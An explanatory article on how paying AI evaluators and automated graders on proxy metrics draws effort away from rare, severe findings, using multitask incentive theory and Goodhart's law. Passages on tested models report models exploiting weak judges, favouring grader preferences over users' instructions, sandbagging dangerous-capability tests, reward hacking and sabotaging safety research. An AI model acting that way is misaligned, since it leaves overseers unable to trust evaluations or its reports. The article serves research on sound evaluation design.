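# Incentives for AI evaluators and automated graders rewarded on proxy metrics

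## Who evaluates AI systems and what they are rewarded for

AI evaluation is the practice of testing an AI system and reporting what it can do, what it tends to do and where it fails. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, and regulators, customers and investors use them to decide how far to trust it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that operate them. It reserves the word "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true.

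An evaluator is a person, team or organisation that tests an AI system and reports what it finds. Ideally, the people who pay, promote or rehire evaluators would reward them in proportion to the harm their work prevents. But prevented harm is very hard to observe, so they usually reward something countable, such as reports finished, flaws logged, successful attacks or agreement with other graders. Each of these is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that people reward in place of the value they want but cannot easily measure.

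Counting flaws works fairly well when they are similar, but flaws in AI systems differ widely in the harm they can cause. A chatbot that gets one train time in fifty wrong has an ordinary flaw. If it also gives usable instructions for a nerve agent once in a million requests, discovering that is a severe finding, meaning a flaw that is rare, hard to find and far more harmful than ordinary flaws. Rewarding evaluators on proxy metrics may draw them away from severe findings. The practical question is when this happens and which reward designs prevent it.

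Evaluators also make two kinds of error: misses, where they do not report a real flaw, and false alarms, where they report a flaw that does not exist.

### The people who test

AI companies have safety teams that test their models. These teams see more of the system than most outsiders do, but they work for an employer with a launch date. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early so that a model ships on time.

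Outside institutes are meant to correct for this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects them to confirm a company's own claims and to add independence and expertise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assesses risks from the most capable models, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Some outsiders now work as embedded evaluators inside an AI company, with access to some internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI made agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire at about the same time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's task is to find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

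Governments also evaluate AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of such bodies, includes nine countries and the European Union.

Two other groups, hourly raters and bug hunters, are rewarded almost entirely on proxy metrics. Hourly raters are contract workers who score or compare model outputs against written guidelines, often quickly. Bug hunters are independent researchers who look for flaws and are paid for each report a company accepts.

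### Automated graders

People cannot read every output of a system that answers millions of questions, so they give much of the work to automated graders, which are AI models that score, criticise or check the output or conduct of another AI system. A judge model reads one answer, or two competing answers, and gives a verdict. A critic model describes what is wrong with an answer, often for a human who then decides. Automated red-teaming agents test a system by writing many attacks meant to make it fail or misbehave. Auditing agents put the tested model through invented scenarios and report on its conduct. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes Bloom, a tool of this general kind, as measuring how often and how severely a chosen behaviour appears across generated scenarios.

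The usual score in automated red-teaming is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader deems successful. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) points out that this rate can change with the grader, even when the attacks and the tested model's answers stay the same. Rewarding a red-teaming agent on its success rate therefore partly rewards it for having a lenient grader.

### Three problems that people confuse

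Complaints about gamed AI tests tend to run together problems that have different causes and different cures.

A developer can tune its model to the test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance while it lasted. AI developers can get a similar effect by accident when test questions leak into training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4. Keeping the questions secret helps, though perhaps less than hoped. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of developers, testers and customers, and found that secret questions narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and reports only summary statistics, so that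 developers cannot train towards particular tasks.

A tested model can fool the grader. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a weak judge model may accept very long wrong answers, and that the model in training then learns to exploit this error. Apollo Research cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) progressed. Models can also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that researchers have made models do this selectively on tests for dangerous capabilities while maintaining their scores on general benchmarks.

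An evaluator that pursues its own score can leave a severe flaw unreported, even when the developer is honest and the model is transparent, because it is not rewarded for looking for the flaw. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes how this could happen with an automated grader. People often adjust a grading rubric until different graders agree, and a rubric tuned that way can miss conduct it does not list, such as a deceptive shortcut. The paper argues this by analogy with military wargaming and does not test it.

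The two problems need different remedies. Fresh, secret test questions make it harder for a developer to train to the test, but they don't change the incentives of an evaluator who is paid per report. The problems can also worsen each other. For example, a grader that has learned only to match other graders is probably easier to fool.

### How rewards reach people and models

Evaluators respond to pay, promotion, contract renewals, access and reputation. One contract can help an evaluator win another. When the European Commission chose SecureBio to develop tests for biological threats, it was the organisation's second major government contract of this kind, after one from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). Access can also be a reward. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it models to study and free computing use. METR has disclosed that this arrangement "incentivize[s]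 a cordial relationship with AI companies", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR says that it tried not to invite pointed comparisons between companies, but that it stands by its conclusions. This suggests that wanting to stay on good terms with companies can affect how an evaluator presents its findings, though it is not evidence that METR buried any.

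Models respond to a reward in training. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out the dominant method for judge models. The judge sees a prompt and two answers, writes out its reasoning and ends on a verdict, c. The training data already contain a label for the better answer, c*. The reward is then

R = 1 if c = c*, and R = 0 otherwise.

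The training algorithm makes the judge more likely to repeat whatever it did in rewarded attempts. The reward R does not depend on the reasons the judge gives. A judge that picks the better answer because it is longer gets the same reward as one that spotted the error in the worse answer.

Reward can also reach a model indirectly, when people try several models or prompts as graders and keep the one that scores best. This selects the grader that best suits the metric, even though nobody trains it, so a lot depends on the metric. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) checked its judge and several alternatives against human labels on 200 answers, counting wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately. All the errors were wrong rejections, which a single agreement figure would not have shown.

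Agreement among graders is a weaker check. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take planted shortcuts, used two judge models that agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 25 cases with clear human labels, each judge matched the human on 19. The researchers had picked mostly hard cases, so the 76% match rate does not estimate the judges' general accuracy. The two judges agreed on 23 labelled cases, but their shared verdict contradicted the human label in five of them. A grader rewarded for agreeing with the other would have lost no reward on those five.

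Rewards shape trained graders more strongly than human evaluators. A human evaluator gets tired and cuts corners even when no metric rewards it. She may also spend an unpaid weekend investigating a worrying result out of professional conscience. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* observes that people are less single-minded than machines and often ignore even obvious ways to raise a score. Training, however, adjusts a model directly towards whatever raised the reward, even if nobody noticed that the opportunity existed. A bad metric therefore probably does more damage to a trained grader than to a person, and a good metric probably does more good.

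A human evaluator with rent to pay will usually prefer a steady fee to a large prize that comes one week in ten, even when the prize is worth more on average. A training algorithm that maximises average reward does not penalise risk, but it often learns little from rare rewards. Common methods have the model attempt the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that scored above the group's average. If the task is to find a hidden flaw and no attempt finds it, all of them score zero and the model learns nothing from the round.

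### Why severe findings are hard to reward

Suppose an evaluator has a forty-hour week to spend on a model. She can find and write up twenty small flaws, at two hours each, or spend the whole week looking for one serious flaw, with a one in ten chance of finding it. If a small flaw does 1 unit of harm and the serious flaw does 1,000, the first option uncovers 20 units of harm and the second uncovers 100 on average. But if her employer pays per report, the first option earns her twenty payments and the second earns a tenth of a payment on average. These numbers are invented, but for a wide range of others, paying per report would also reward the less valuable work more.

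Evaluators may get only a week to test a model before release. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its model Astra, and SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard among evaluators says that at least twenty are often necessary. Government bodies also have limited resources. A discussion summary from UK AISI notes that evaluators have limited money, people and time, and calls prioritisation essential.

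Paying an evaluator much more for finding a serious flaw, which is the obvious fix, doesn't reward a careful search that finds nothing. Nine times in ten her search will find nothing, and she will submit the same clean report as a colleague who didn't search at all.

How much should a clean report reassure anyone? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for a fixed set of test prompts. Imagine that a model either does harm on one prompt in 1,000 or, after a claimed improvement, on one in 2,000. A tester runs 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public set, and sees no harm. The result is slightly less likely under the higher rate, by a factor of

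(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77.

A reader who began at even odds would still see about a 44% chance that the higher rate is the true one. To multiply the odds of the higher rate by τ, a tester needs roughly −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) clean prompts, where p is the higher harm rate and r is the lower rate divided by the higher. Halving the odds takes 138 prompts when the harm rate is one in 100, about 1,400 at one in 1,000, and about 140,000 at one in 100,000.

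Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, still sees some value in such tests. At a harm rate of one in 100, passing all 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. A skilled search can also provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign would elicit harm from a dangerous model nine times in ten and from an acceptable one once in ten. If one run of that campaign finds no harm, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, the same reduction as from passing about 4,400 fixed prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate.

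Reports that find no problems can therefore differ greatly in value, and readers often can't tell them apart. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. As a result, most reports give little basis for rewarding auditors who search carefully.

Waiting for events to settle the matter does not help much. Some failures appear only at scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the example of a model that behaves safely in a small trial but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Other failures may never come to light. According to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), the truth about suspected sabotage would likely stay unresolved outside an experiment, which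 leaves no firm basis for awarding a detection bonus. And if the developer fixes a severe flaw before release, no disaster follows, so nobody can show how bad it would have been.

False alarms also come to light much faster than misses. A developer has every reason to contest a false alarm, and the evaluator's reputation can suffer within days. A miss may surface years later, after the contract has ended, or not at all. An evaluator who cannot quite confirm a strange and possibly serious result will therefore often find it safer to leave it out.

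## Economic theory: why pay for one task draws effort from another

An evaluator may have to choose between logging small flaws, which her employer can count, and searching for a serious one, which is work it can't count. Economists analyse such choices with the multitask model, in which one agent divides effort among several tasks, not all of them measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom developed the model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), partly to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could pay for results. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

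### Linear pay and competing tasks

Let t1 be the evaluator's effort on routine flaws and t2 her effort on severe ones. Her employer sees only a score x, which equals t1 plus random noise, and pays her

pay = s + b·x,

where s is a salary and b is the bonus rate. The bonus rate is the incentive strength, meaning how much the reward changes when the measured score changes by one unit.

Her effort costs her C(t1, t2) and brings her employer a benefit B(t1, t2). If she dislikes risk, the noise in her pay costs her a further ½·r·b²·σ², where r is her aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. The salary only moves money between the two of them, so the best contract maximises their joint surplus:

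B(t1, t2) − C(t1, t2) − ½·r·b²·σ².

Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown in earlier work that a straight-line bonus is the best possible contract if the agent can keep adjusting her effort as results come in, the noise is normally distributed, and her attitude to risk is constant.

The evaluator chooses her effort for her own benefit, not to maximise B. She works on routine flaws until the burden of one more unit of effort equals b, her pay for that unit. Severe flaws earn her nothing, so she stops searching for them as soon as more searching would be a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like to work up to a point, so in their model she still does some unpaid searching.

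Suppose a higher bonus brings one more unit of routine effort. If the evaluator is now busier, searching for severe flaws has become more of a burden and she cuts it by some amount k. (In the notation of calculus, k = C12/C22, the rate at which routine work raises the marginal cost of searching, divided by the rate at which searching raises its own.) If one more unit of routine effort is worth B1 and one more unit of searching is worth B2, the employer gains only B1 − k·B2 from the change. When the score has no noise, this is also the best bonus rate:

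b = B1 − k·B2.

Noise moves the best rate towards zero. Suppose B1 is 1 and B2 is 5. If each unit of routine effort displaces a fifth of a unit of searching, the best bonus is zero, even though routine work is valuable and the employer measures it perfectly. If it displaces more than that, the best rate is negative, so the employer would ideally fine her for each report. She could avoid the fine by not reporting flaws, so the lowest useful rate is zero.

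But k can also be negative. She may learn how the model behaves from routine testing, which would make severe flaws easier to find. The employer should then pay more for routine work than it is worth on its own.

### When a fixed wage beats any bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result concerns a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. The result needs three assumptions, restated here for the evaluator. First, her hours on the two tasks are interchangeable, so the burden of her work depends only on the total, t1 + t2. Second, she works willingly up to some number of hours, and more work is a burden only beyond that point. Third, the unmeasured task is essential, so B is zero whenever t2 is zero.

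With no bonus, she works the hours she is willing to work and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she follows her employer's instructions and produces something of value. With any positive bonus, only the hours she spends on routine flaws earn her extra money, and searching takes just as much effort, so she spends every hour on routine flaws. She may work longer hours than before, but without searching, the essential task, her work is worth nothing. A negative bonus makes her drop routine work entirely, which is no better than paying a fixed wage and telling her how to divide her time. A fixed wage therefore beats any bonus. This result doesn't depend on noise or risk aversion, so it holds even when the task is measured perfectly and the agent doesn't mind risk.

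An AI evaluation that doesn't search for severe flaws still has some value, but the conclusion can hold even so. In the previous section's invented example, a forty-hour week of searching for severe flaws uncovered five times as much harm on average as a week on routine flaws. An evaluator who switched entirely to routine flaws would need to work 200 hours a week to uncover as much harm, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

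The assumption that she follows instructions on a fixed wage seems weaker to me than the one about essential tasks, because her employer can't check whether she searched.

If she even slightly prefers easy work, she will do it. If she would idle without a bonus, paying her to find routine flaws is better than offering no bonus.

### Separate jobs and tighter rules

Employers can also change how they divide tasks between workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom model two identical workers and many small tasks, some harder to measure than others. They find that each task should belong to only one worker, and that one worker should take the easily measured tasks while the other takes the rest. The worker with the easily measured tasks should have stronger incentives and work harder than the other. Because she has no unmeasured tasks to neglect, the employer can safely pay her for results.

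For AI evaluation, this suggests paying one team by the report to run standard tests and log routine flaws, and paying another team a salary to look for severe ones. The salaried team should not also be paid by the report, because that would draw its effort away from severe flaws.

Holmstrom and Milgrom call this analysis a first pass and warn that some tasks cannot be separated. For example, a factory worker can always trade care for speed. Evaluation probably has the same problem, because a strange result in a routine test may be the first sign of a severe flaw. A tester who earns money per report has little reason to stop and pass that result on.

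An employer that can't measure the main task well enough to reward it can also make that task more attractive by restricting what else the worker may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies partly this way. By the same logic, an employer should not let a salaried evaluator hunt for bug bounties during working hours.

Strong incentives are safer when the worker owns something that loses value if she neglects the unmeasured task. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentives. In the model, franchisees can have strong incentives because they also own the restaurant's long-term value and won't run it down for a quick profit. An independent evaluator owns its reputation, which could discourage neglect in the same way, but only if clients eventually learn what the evaluator missed.

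### Baker's measure of distortion

A metric usually captures only some of the valuable work and gives it the wrong weight. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) builds on his 1992 model and describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Distortion is the mismatch between the effort a metric rewards and the effort that produces value.

In a simple version of the model, the evaluator chooses a list of efforts a = (a1, a2), with routine flaws first and severe flaws second. The value of her work is f·a = f1·a1 + f2·a2, and her score is g·a. Effort costs her ½|a|², where |a|² = a1² + a2². With a bonus rate b, she maximises b(g·a) − ½|a|² and chooses

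a = b·g.

The bonus rate therefore changes how much she works but not how she divides her effort, which always follows the metric's weights. The surplus, value minus the cost of effort, is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|². It is largest at b = f·g/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). Ideal effort would be a = f, with a surplus of ½|f|². Dividing one by the other gives the share of the ideal surplus that the best bonus achieves:

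(f·g)² / (|f|²·|g|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows.

Suppose severe flaws matter five times as much as routine ones, so f = (1, 5), but the metric mostly counts routine flaws, with g = (4, 1). Then f·g is 9, |g|² is 17 and |f|² is 26. The best bonus rate is 9/17, which yields 81/442, or about 18%, of the ideal surplus.

| Bonus rate | Routine effort | Severe effort | Score | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
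|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/17 (best) | 2.1 | 0.5 | 9 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 18/17 (doubled) | 4.2 | 1.1 | 18 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 36/17 (quadrupled) | 8.5 | 2.1 | 36 | 19.1 | 38.1 | −19.1 |
| Ideal effort | 1 | 5 | 9 | 26 | 13 | 13 |

Doubling the best bonus rate eliminates the surplus, and quadrupling it makes the work worth far less than it costs. An employer who watched only the score would see it rise from 9 to 18 to 36 and might think the policy was working. The score is also 9 under both the best bonus and ideal effort, although ideal effort produces more than five times as much value.

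Changing the metric's weights helps much more than changing the bonus rate. If the metric gave both kinds of effort equal weight, the best bonus would achieve 69% of the ideal surplus. The employer could equalize the weights by paying more for severe flaws or less for routine ones, with the same result, because only the ratio of the weights matters.

Paying for rare findings makes the score noisier, which increases risk, Baker's second property. If the evaluator dislikes risk, the term |g|² in the surplus becomes |g|² + rσ². A metric with exactly the right weights, g = (1, 5), then achieves 26/(26 + rσ²) of the ideal surplus. It beats the noiseless but distorted metric until rσ² reaches about 116, more than four times |g|². An employer should therefore accept a lot of noise to get better weights.

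The two models give different results for the neglected task. In the table, severe effort rises with the bonus but stays well below the ideal, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model with interchangeable hours, it falls to zero. They differ because in Baker's formula for the cost of effort, working more on one task doesn't make the other harder. Adding a term c·a1·a2 to the cost makes the tasks compete. With the weights above, a higher bonus then reduces severe effort whenever c is greater than ¼ and the evaluator was already doing some.

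Evaluators with a few days to test a model probably resemble the second case, because they can't add hours. Those with months may be closer to the first. A study that finds more severe flaws after a bonus goes up would therefore not show that the bonus was well designed.

### Evaluators with several masters

Many evaluators answer to more than one party, as public agencies often do. Dixit (2002), in *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector*, reviews incentive theory and case studies from such agencies. Agencies with several masters tend to have weak incentives because the masters' rewards offset one another.

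Suppose a developer wants an evaluator to be fast and a regulator wants it to be thorough, and both draw on the same hours. The regulator can encourage thoroughness by rewarding it or by penalising speed. If the developer offers 10 for each unit of speed and the regulator takes away 8, the evaluator gains only 2 per unit. The developer can likewise weaken the regulator's rewards by penalising thoroughness.

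Weak incentives may help when the most important task is unmeasured, as in the fixed-wage result. But the rewards cancel only if the masters have similar power. A developer who controls access to the model may have much more influence than a regulator who reads the report afterwards.

*Incentives in Common Agency* proposes contingent monitoring as a way around the problem. It finds that this monitoring can lead several principals to coordinate, so that the agent sees her tasks as complements. This requires her risk aversion to fall fast enough as she gets richer, which would be hard to establish for any particular evaluator.

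*Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments*, by Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian, gives a different reason for weak incentives in government. Firms may be unable to resist paying more to employees who distort their effort to look good. Governments may find it easier to resist, because government operation makes it harder to compare workers' performance. This supports having public institutes search for severe flaws, provided that their staff work well without bonuses.

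### The multitask model applied to AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. They argue that any AI agent optimised against a limited evaluation will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. Automated graders are AI agents too, so the argument should cover them. The paper reports no experiments and rests on five axioms:

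1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited effort to allocate.
5. When an agent can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

Wang and Huang then assume that the agent behaves as if it gave each measured dimension the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and each unmeasured one the weight (1 − λ)w. Here w is the dimension's true value, r is its reward, and λ is the degree to which the reward, rather than the designer's real goal, drives behaviour. Their distortion index is the agent's weight divided by w.

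Suppose that routine flaws have a true value of 1 and a reward of 4, that severe flaws have a true value of 5 and no reward, and that λ is ½. The agent then gives both a weight of 2.5. If results grow with the square root of effort, it divides its effort equally between them, whereas the ideal split is 1 to 25 in favor of severe flaws. The equal split achieves 83% of the maximum possible value.

The first axiom clearly holds for evaluation work. The fourth is also reasonable, although effort on one dimension can improve another, and Wang and Huang accept that this reduces the distortion. The third can fail when rewards are so rare that a model never receives one during training.

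The second axiom is too weak to support the conclusion. A single score of a1 + 5·a2 has fewer dimensions than the quality it measures, but in the example above it has the right weights and causes no distortion. The proof also has to assume that unmeasured dimensions earn no reward. This assumption is often realistic for severe flaws, since nobody can score a flaw that everyone missed, but it depends on the metric and doesn't follow from the axioms.

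The fifth axiom supports a separate claim about agents with many tools. If every pair of tools adds a dimension, ten tools create 55 dimensions and a hundred create 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with ten tools and 10% with a hundred. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls. But in their own formula, an agent with no measured dimensions gives everything the weight (1 − λ)w, which produces the ideal division of effort. This is the fixed-wage result again, so distortion can't keep rising as coverage approaches zero.

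They also propose calculating the distortion index before deployment to predict where an agent will cut corners. This is useful because developers can often inspect a reward model in a way that employers can't inspect a manager's judgement. However, the paper claims that when effort is equally productive everywhere, the dimension with the higher index gets more effort. In the example above, the indices are 2.5 and 0.5, yet the efforts are equal. The claim holds only when the dimensions matter equally, and severe and routine flaws don't.

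Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, use the multitask model to decide how much each question in a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, should count. The AI developer is the agent, and the benchmark's designer sets the weights. For a single question, the best weight is

v = x·w / (x + r·s),

where w is the social value of doing better on it, x is how easily the developer can improve, s is the noise in the result and r is the developer's aversion to risk. A question with a value of 5 that is hard to improve on (x = 1) and noisy (r·s = 4) gets a weight of 1. So does a noiseless question with a value of only 1. The formula can therefore give a severe risk little weight, even when the designer knows how much it matters.

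Haupt and colleagues estimated what it would cost to improve a small model's answers. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest method for about half the questions, reinforcement learning for 35% and more pretraining for 14%. A plain average score would therefore probably steer developers towards whatever fine-tuning improves cheaply. Their measure of social value comes from workers' preferences about AI at work and leaves out safety. Their economic model also counts only what the benchmark's questions measure, so it can't show developers neglecting a risk that no question covers.

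### Trained graders and motivated professionals

Some of these assumptions, including risk aversion, fail for a trained grader, but neither the fixed-wage result nor the 18% figure depends on risk aversion.

The cost of effort matters more. In Baker's model, an excessive bonus does harm because the evaluator's extra effort costs more than it produces. An automated grader uses computing power but has no comparable personal cost, and in the table the value of the work keeps rising with the bonus, so the harm must have another source. One possible source is limited capacity. If the total size of the effort, |a|, is fixed, a grader trained on the distorted metric achieves cos θ, or 43%, of the possible value, however strongly its developer trains it. The harm may also come from the selection effects behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its worth once it becomes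 a target.

Incentive strength also works differently in training than in pay. Some training methods rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, so doubling every reward has no effect. Developers instead adjust the strength of the incentive by changing the length of training and the penalty for moving away from the original model.

People on a fixed wage may still put in some effort because they enjoy work up to a point, but a trained grader doesn't. The closest equivalent of a fixed wage is to give the grader instructions without training it on the metric, and its performance then depends on what it learned earlier. Separating jobs is easier than with people because a developer can train one copy of the grader to find routine flaws and another to find severe ones, but the second copy still needs a reward that somebody can calculate.

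Baker's premise that an evaluator does nothing without a bonus fails for a motivated professional. Suppose she cares about the value of her work half as much as she should, so her effort without a bonus is half the ideal, (0.5, 2.5). On a fixed wage, she achieves 75% of the ideal surplus, compared with 18% for the unmotivated evaluator on the best bonus. The best bonus rate for her is half the earlier rate of 9/17, and it raises her share only to 80%. The full 9/17 would leave her at 75%, the same as a fixed wage.

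Chaigneau's *Misaligned agents* (2026) argues that firms should hire managers who care more than the firm does about the poorly measured parts of the job. The firm can then pay strong bonuses for the well-measured parts and rely on the managers' own preferences to keep them working on the rest. An AI company could hire evaluators who are unusually worried about severe flaws and still pay them for routine reports. This would work only if the company could recognise such people when hiring and the bonus didn't weaken their motivation. Canton's *Power of Incentives in Public Organizations When Employees Are Intrinsically Motivated* adds intrinsic motivation to the multitask model because performance pay might interact with that motivation.

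## Goodhart's law: how a score and real value come apart under pressure

In the multitask model, an evaluator moves her effort towards whatever her employer measures. Goodhart's law covers this case, and it also covers the case where nobody changes their effort but a score can still mislead because someone used it to pick a winner.

The law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked incomes and inflation most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures that had become targets seemed to have fared worst. This history comes from *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that appears to reproduce the economist Charles Goodhart's own account. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend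 to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In an interview quoted in Radix UK's blog post *Big data*, Goodhart calls his law "a throwaway line in a speech". The post adds that people who set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation. An AI company that chose its evaluators' metric could have the same motive.

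### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms. It doesn't discuss AI evaluators, so the examples below are hypothetical.

The regressional mechanism needs only measurement noise. Suppose that a grader's score equals its true value plus noise that averages zero. The grader with the best score is probably good, but it probably also got lucky. If value and noise are independent and both follow a normal (bell) curve, a grader with score m has an expected value of

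E[value | score = m] = μ + (m − μ) · Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise)),

where μ is the average value and Var is the variance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive a version of this formula.

If a company tests 100 graders whose true values average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise in their scores has the same standard deviation, the best score will be about 85 on average. The grader that earned it will have a true value of only about 68 on average. The company is still much better off with this grader than with an average one, but it would be wrong to treat 85 as the grader's true value.

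*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this mechanism as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it. Both are right in a sense, because the formula corrects the company's estimate but can't recover the information lost to noise. The correction can also change the company's choice when some scores are noisier than others, since a grader tested on 50 answers needs a larger discount than one tested on 5,000.

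In the extremal mechanism, selecting for high scores leads to cases unlike those in which people first observed the relationship between the score and real value. Among red-teaming agents that log between 5 and 30 flaws a day, those that log more may well be better. But if a company searches thousands of agents and finds one that logs 5,000 a day, that agent has probably found one trick and repeated it. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the behaviour changes sharply.

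The causal mechanism operates when someone intervenes to raise the score. Careful graders often agree with each other because they notice the same real flaws. A manager who sees this might tell graders to confer before submitting their verdicts. Agreement would rise even if they found no more flaws than before, and the manager could no longer use it to identify careful graders.

The adversarial mechanism involves another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Similarly, an AI company that pays its developers for each flaw they find gives them a reason to leave flaws in early versions. The other party can also act before anyone offers a reward. A vendor who knows that customers choose graders by their score on a public test can build fifty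 graders and offer only the top scorer.

These mechanisms often occur together, but they need different remedies. For instance, a larger test reduces noise but doesn't stop a developer from planting flaws.

### When errors can be enormous

With normal noise, choosing a higher score always leads to a higher expected value. This can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. (Formally, the chance of exceeding a level x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.)

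In the table below, value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The middle column assumes normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. The last column assumes errors from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1, a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

| Score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
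| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

If errors are normally distributed, a score of 10 is very unlikely and requires both high value and good luck. If errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 10 is much more likely to come from a single huge error, so it provides almost no information about value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the strong form of the law. They show that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores correlate with lower value among the top scorers.

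*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when only candidates scoring above a rising threshold are selected. If value and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected value of the selected candidates falls back to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises, so choosing the very top scorers becomes no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, expected value instead grows without limit.

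They find a similar problem in training. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, hoping to keep it where the reward is reliable. They measure the movement by the KL divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the original probability of output x and P(x) is its probability after training. Heavy-tailed errors make this penalty easy to evade. Suppose that one output in a trillion earns a mistaken reward of a million. If training raises the frequency of such outputs to one in 100,000, the average reward rises by 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. Always picking the better of two ordinary answers has a KL divergence of about 0.19, more than a thousand times as much. A critic model trained this way could earn an excellent average reward even though nearly all its criticisms were no better than before.

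To gauge how likely this is in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, which are automated graders trained to predict which answers people prefer. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. This suggests the errors are light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it. Kwa and colleagues also think training would be more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence than to settle on these rare, extreme outputs.

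Their reassuring results for light-tailed errors assume that error and value are independent, which they say is probably false in practice. The assumption seems especially doubtful for evaluation, because severe flaws are often unusual and graders may make their largest errors on them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises Goodhart's law without assuming independence.

Developers can prevent the catastrophic case by capping the reward. For evaluators, though, a cap low enough to exclude huge errors could also remove most of the reward for finding a severe flaw. A severe flaw may do a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary one, so the value of a finding can itself be heavy-tailed, and a huge score may be accurate. It may be better to have people check the few highest-scoring reports before anyone pays for them or trains on them.

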